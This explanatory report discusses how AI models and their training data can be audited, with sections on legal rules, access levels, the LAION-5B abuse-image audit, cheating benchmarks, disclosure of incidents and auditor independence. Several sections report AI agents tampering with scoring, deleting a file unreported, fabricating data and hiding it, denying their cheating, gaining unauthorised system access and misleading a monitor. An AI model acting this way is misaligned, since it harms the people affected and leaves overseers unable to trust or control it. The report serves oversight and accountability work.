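People who sue over bad advice will gain little from the summaries. In the warfarin case, a missing summary would probably not be the kind of safety violation that leads an EU court to presume a defect, because the summary exists to protect rights over data rather than patients' safety. The AI Act sets rules on the quality of training data, but only for high-risk uses. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for most of these systems until December 2027, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

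The AI Office's other powers are better suited to investigating a model's behaviour. Gao explains that the Office can demand technical documents, test a model, require access to it and order the developer to fix problems. Members of the public can also report suspected violations, and companies that build products on a model can complain if its developer hasn't given them adequate documentation. A garage chain could use such a complaint to ask for information that will never appear in a public summary.

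## What can an audit establish about a model and its data?

An audit can establish that a dataset contains certain material, or how often a model failed a particular set of tests, but not that the model will behave well in situations nobody tested. Access also limits what an auditor can find out, and the developers of the leading commercial models mostly decide who gets it.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, usually against standards set beforehand. A company's own audit team can see a great deal, but the public rarely sees its results and has little reason to trust them. Outside auditors are more credible, but they depend on what the developer kept.

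### Four things to audit

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, proposed three kinds of audit: of the developer's procedures, of the model before release, and of each application built on it. An audit of the training data can be treated as a fourth. For the garage chain's chatbot, the questions would be roughly these:

| What the auditor examines | General question | Question about the garage chatbot |
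|---|---|---|
| The dataset | What is in the training data, and where did it come from? | Does the corpus contain wrong brake procedures? |
| The model | What can the model do, and how often does it fail in tests? | How often does it get a brake procedure wrong? |
| The application | Is this product safe for the people who use it? | Does the chatbot send brake questions to a mechanic? |
| The developer's procedures | Did the developer take proper care? | Who tested the repair advice, and what did they do about failures? |

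Passing one of these audits is weak evidence of passing the others. A harmless-looking dataset, such as Graham and colleagues' economics answers, can still produce a politically slanted model. A model that does well in general tests can still be dangerous in the garage chain's product if the chain's instructions tell it never to refer customers to staff. Mökander and colleagues therefore wanted each audit to draw on the others' findings. For example, the chatbot's auditors should get a list of the weaknesses that the model's auditors found.

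### What more access adds

Much of the current argument about access goes back to *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Auditors with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. This is enough to prove that a failure happens. For example, Murray and colleagues used only black-box access to show that Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes rejected correct sums.

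Auditors who can also work with the model's internals can look for failures more effectively. They can calculate which prompt changes would make a harmful answer more likely, which is much faster than guessing. They can fine-tune a copy to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability, or check whether its internal activity suggests it has recognised a test.

Finding the cause of a failure usually also requires the training data, as it did with Tülu 3's accidental habits. Data and weights don't show what the developer knew, so auditors also need internal test results, emails and conversations with staff. These could show that somebody noticed a problem and released the model anyway.

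Developers reasonably worry that wider access will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest contracts, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and software that lets auditors run tests on a model's internals without copying the weights. Auditors also need good security. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

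### How outsiders audited LAION-5B

LAION-5B was an index of about 5.85 billion images on the web, each listed as a link with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 for anyone to download. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

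Because viewing or keeping such images is generally a crime, Thiel searched without looking at the pictures. LAION had published a score for each image estimating how likely it was to be sexually explicit. Thiel used the scores to choose candidates, then had software compare their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. This and related searches produced 3,226 suspected cases, and outside bodies, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008 of them. The original number was probably higher, because fingerprints can match only images the authorities already know about and many links had stopped working.

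Thiel needed the whole index because the confirmed images made up about one in 5.8 million entries. A random sample of a million links would probably have missed them all.

LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers.

Cleaning the index did not change models already trained with it. These included Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator whose weights anyone could download. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on it unless they had safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 but couldn't recall copies other people had made. The audit also didn't measure how much the illegal images had affected the model. An image generator can combine things it learned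 from separate legal images, so a cleaner dataset might not have prevented all the harm.

Outsiders could not have audited a closed dataset in this way. Nobody can compare the broad categories in OpenAI's public summary with a list of fingerprints. A developer can run the check itself, or invite a child protection organisation to run it on the developer's computers, but the public would have to trust their account. LAION's openness exposed it to criticism. A company with a similar but secret dataset might have escaped that criticism, which gives anyone deciding whether to publish their data a reason not to.

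### Comparing models without seeing their data

Behavioural audits are possible even when the training data is secret. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

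Most public information about the safety of models comes from their developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. Gray Swan's results let a buyer compare models from different companies on the same tasks:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
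| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean much less. In 300 runs, rates of 0.8% and 1.1% would be about two and three cases of cheating. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's cheating rate, since Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

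An average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the first model, but it couldn't distinguish the two models by their average scores.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Otherwise a crawler might collect the questions along with other people's discussions of them, and a model could score well by remembering the answers. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from fully checking whether the questions are fair.

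Deciding what counts as cheating is also difficult. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or other models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks, in a form that software can detect automatically. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it.

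The British result doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low figures for some models, because the tasks were different. A cheating rate describes a model's behaviour on a particular set of tasks, and users may ask for something very different. Even on the tested tasks, a clean record can't rule out rare failures. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. During limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

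### Is the tested model the one that people use?

A model's public name may not identify a single system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, explain that the name refers to a service made up of weights, standing instructions, safety filters, search tools, hardware and other software. The company can change any of these without changing the name, and may give different customers different versions at the same time.

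They describe the problem with a simple formula:

r(i; c) = s

A model's name is stable over a period, or across a group of users, if the same complete system answers every time somebody uses it. Otherwise, an auditor's finding may still be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether it applies to the system a customer used.

Suppose an auditor tests the garage chatbot's model on Monday, the developer adjusts a filter on Wednesday, and a customer gets bad brake advice on Friday. The audit report doesn't show whether Friday's system would have passed. The developer may have made the change honestly, even to improve safety.

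Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed information they could find from a provider, a code that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system that produced them. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. No name was stable enough to tie an audit to one system, even when it included a date and was supposed to refer to a fixed version. The code may change because of a harmless software update that doesn't affect the model's behavior, but an outsider can't tell such a change from an important one.

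They suggest two remedies. The provider's computers could produce a cryptographic certificate of what they are running, much as AIBoMGen signs a record of training, but this needs the provider's cooperation. Or outsiders could regularly send the same questions and check whether the pattern of answers had changed. This method is weaker against deliberate deception, because a provider that knew the questions could adjust a new system to answer them like the old one.

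The problem is smaller for models whose weights anyone can download, because an auditor can publish a hash of the files they tested. Even then, a company that runs the model for its customers may use a compressed version or add its own filters.

### Reporting problems after release

Because tests miss some problems, auditors also need records of what went wrong later. Developers hold most of these records, and until recently they had few settled rules about what to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), independent researchers had reconstructed the episode from a public website's edit history. As with LAION-5B, this was possible because the evidence was outside the company's control.

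Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one case, described in *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI* (Kitson, 2026), a model couldn't find the data it needed, made some up and at first tried to hide this. OpenAI also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

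The framework is voluntary, so the public still depends on OpenAI to find problems and decide whether they are worth reporting. EU rules only partly fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The website incident didn't clearly fit either category.

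User reports could also help an auditor decide what to test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 incidents from public posts. But a language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them all. They also can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures went unreported.

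### The incident that Anthropic missed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access.

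That search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A preliminary scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

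So the prospect of an outside investigation had already improved the company's own investigation. The wider search found all the known cases and is much better evidence than the original search, but it still relied on Claude's judgement. When Anthropic tested another kind of AI monitor on the incidents, the monitor missed the most worrying one because the misbehaving model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

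Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later re-ran parts of the transcripts with the evidence altered and concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss signs that the systems were real. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. An outside auditor who had seen only the July account would have had little basis for challenging it.

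Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated that its models could misbehave this severely. Anthropic had never tested them on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. It searched its training data and records for the source of the models' biased reasoning, but found no single root cause. Full access lets an auditor look for a cause, but methods for tracing behaviour to training data are still too weak to guarantee an answer.

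Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR's investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with them. It runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. METR had already taken part in a shorter investigation of an incident at OpenAI, in which two of its staff worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

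### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

The developer usually chooses its auditors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with four research organisations, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* reports that the assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data. That is far more access than most outsiders have had, but the pilots examine OpenAI's models, tests and safeguards, and nobody has announced an audit of the whole training corpus.

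The pilots are also limited in time and scope. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

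Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a useful condition that allows Apollo to publicly explain the limits of its work. If Apollo can't examine something important, readers can at least find that out.

An auditor who depends on a developer for access has a reason not to upset it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous four years as relevant. The standard also can't do much about evaluators who hope the developer will invite them back.

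Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. For example, Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so the example shows a weakness in the rules but doesn't show that anyone has biased an assessment.

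Funding can compromise an auditor's independence even when developers don't pay for audits. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the organization has never carried out a paid evaluation and received no money directly from AI developers in 2025. But 32% of its revenue that year came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models. Publishing the percentages lets readers judge Transluce's independence for themselves, but it doesn't remove its dependence on these donations.

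### What happens after a bad result?

Often, no one is required to act on an audit's findings. Gray Swan can publish a high cheating rate, and buyers may choose another model, but it can't make a developer fix anything. LAION withdrew its dataset because of the findings, although no auditor had the power to order it to.

Some audits in the EU have legal force. Verma and colleagues explain that certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric ones, need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task. If the system fails the assessment, the company can't lawfully put it on the market until it fixes the problem. But most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet, and an ordinary repair chatbot would probably not fall under them. The AI Office can order changes to general-purpose models.

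A buyer can make some consequences automatic by contract. The garage chain could require its supplier to pay for a monthly test by an auditor the chain chooses, and to suspend brake advice if the error rate exceeds an agreed limit. The supplier would also have to announce changes to the model so the chain knew when to repeat the test. A large chain might get those terms, but a single garage would probably have to accept whatever the developer offers.
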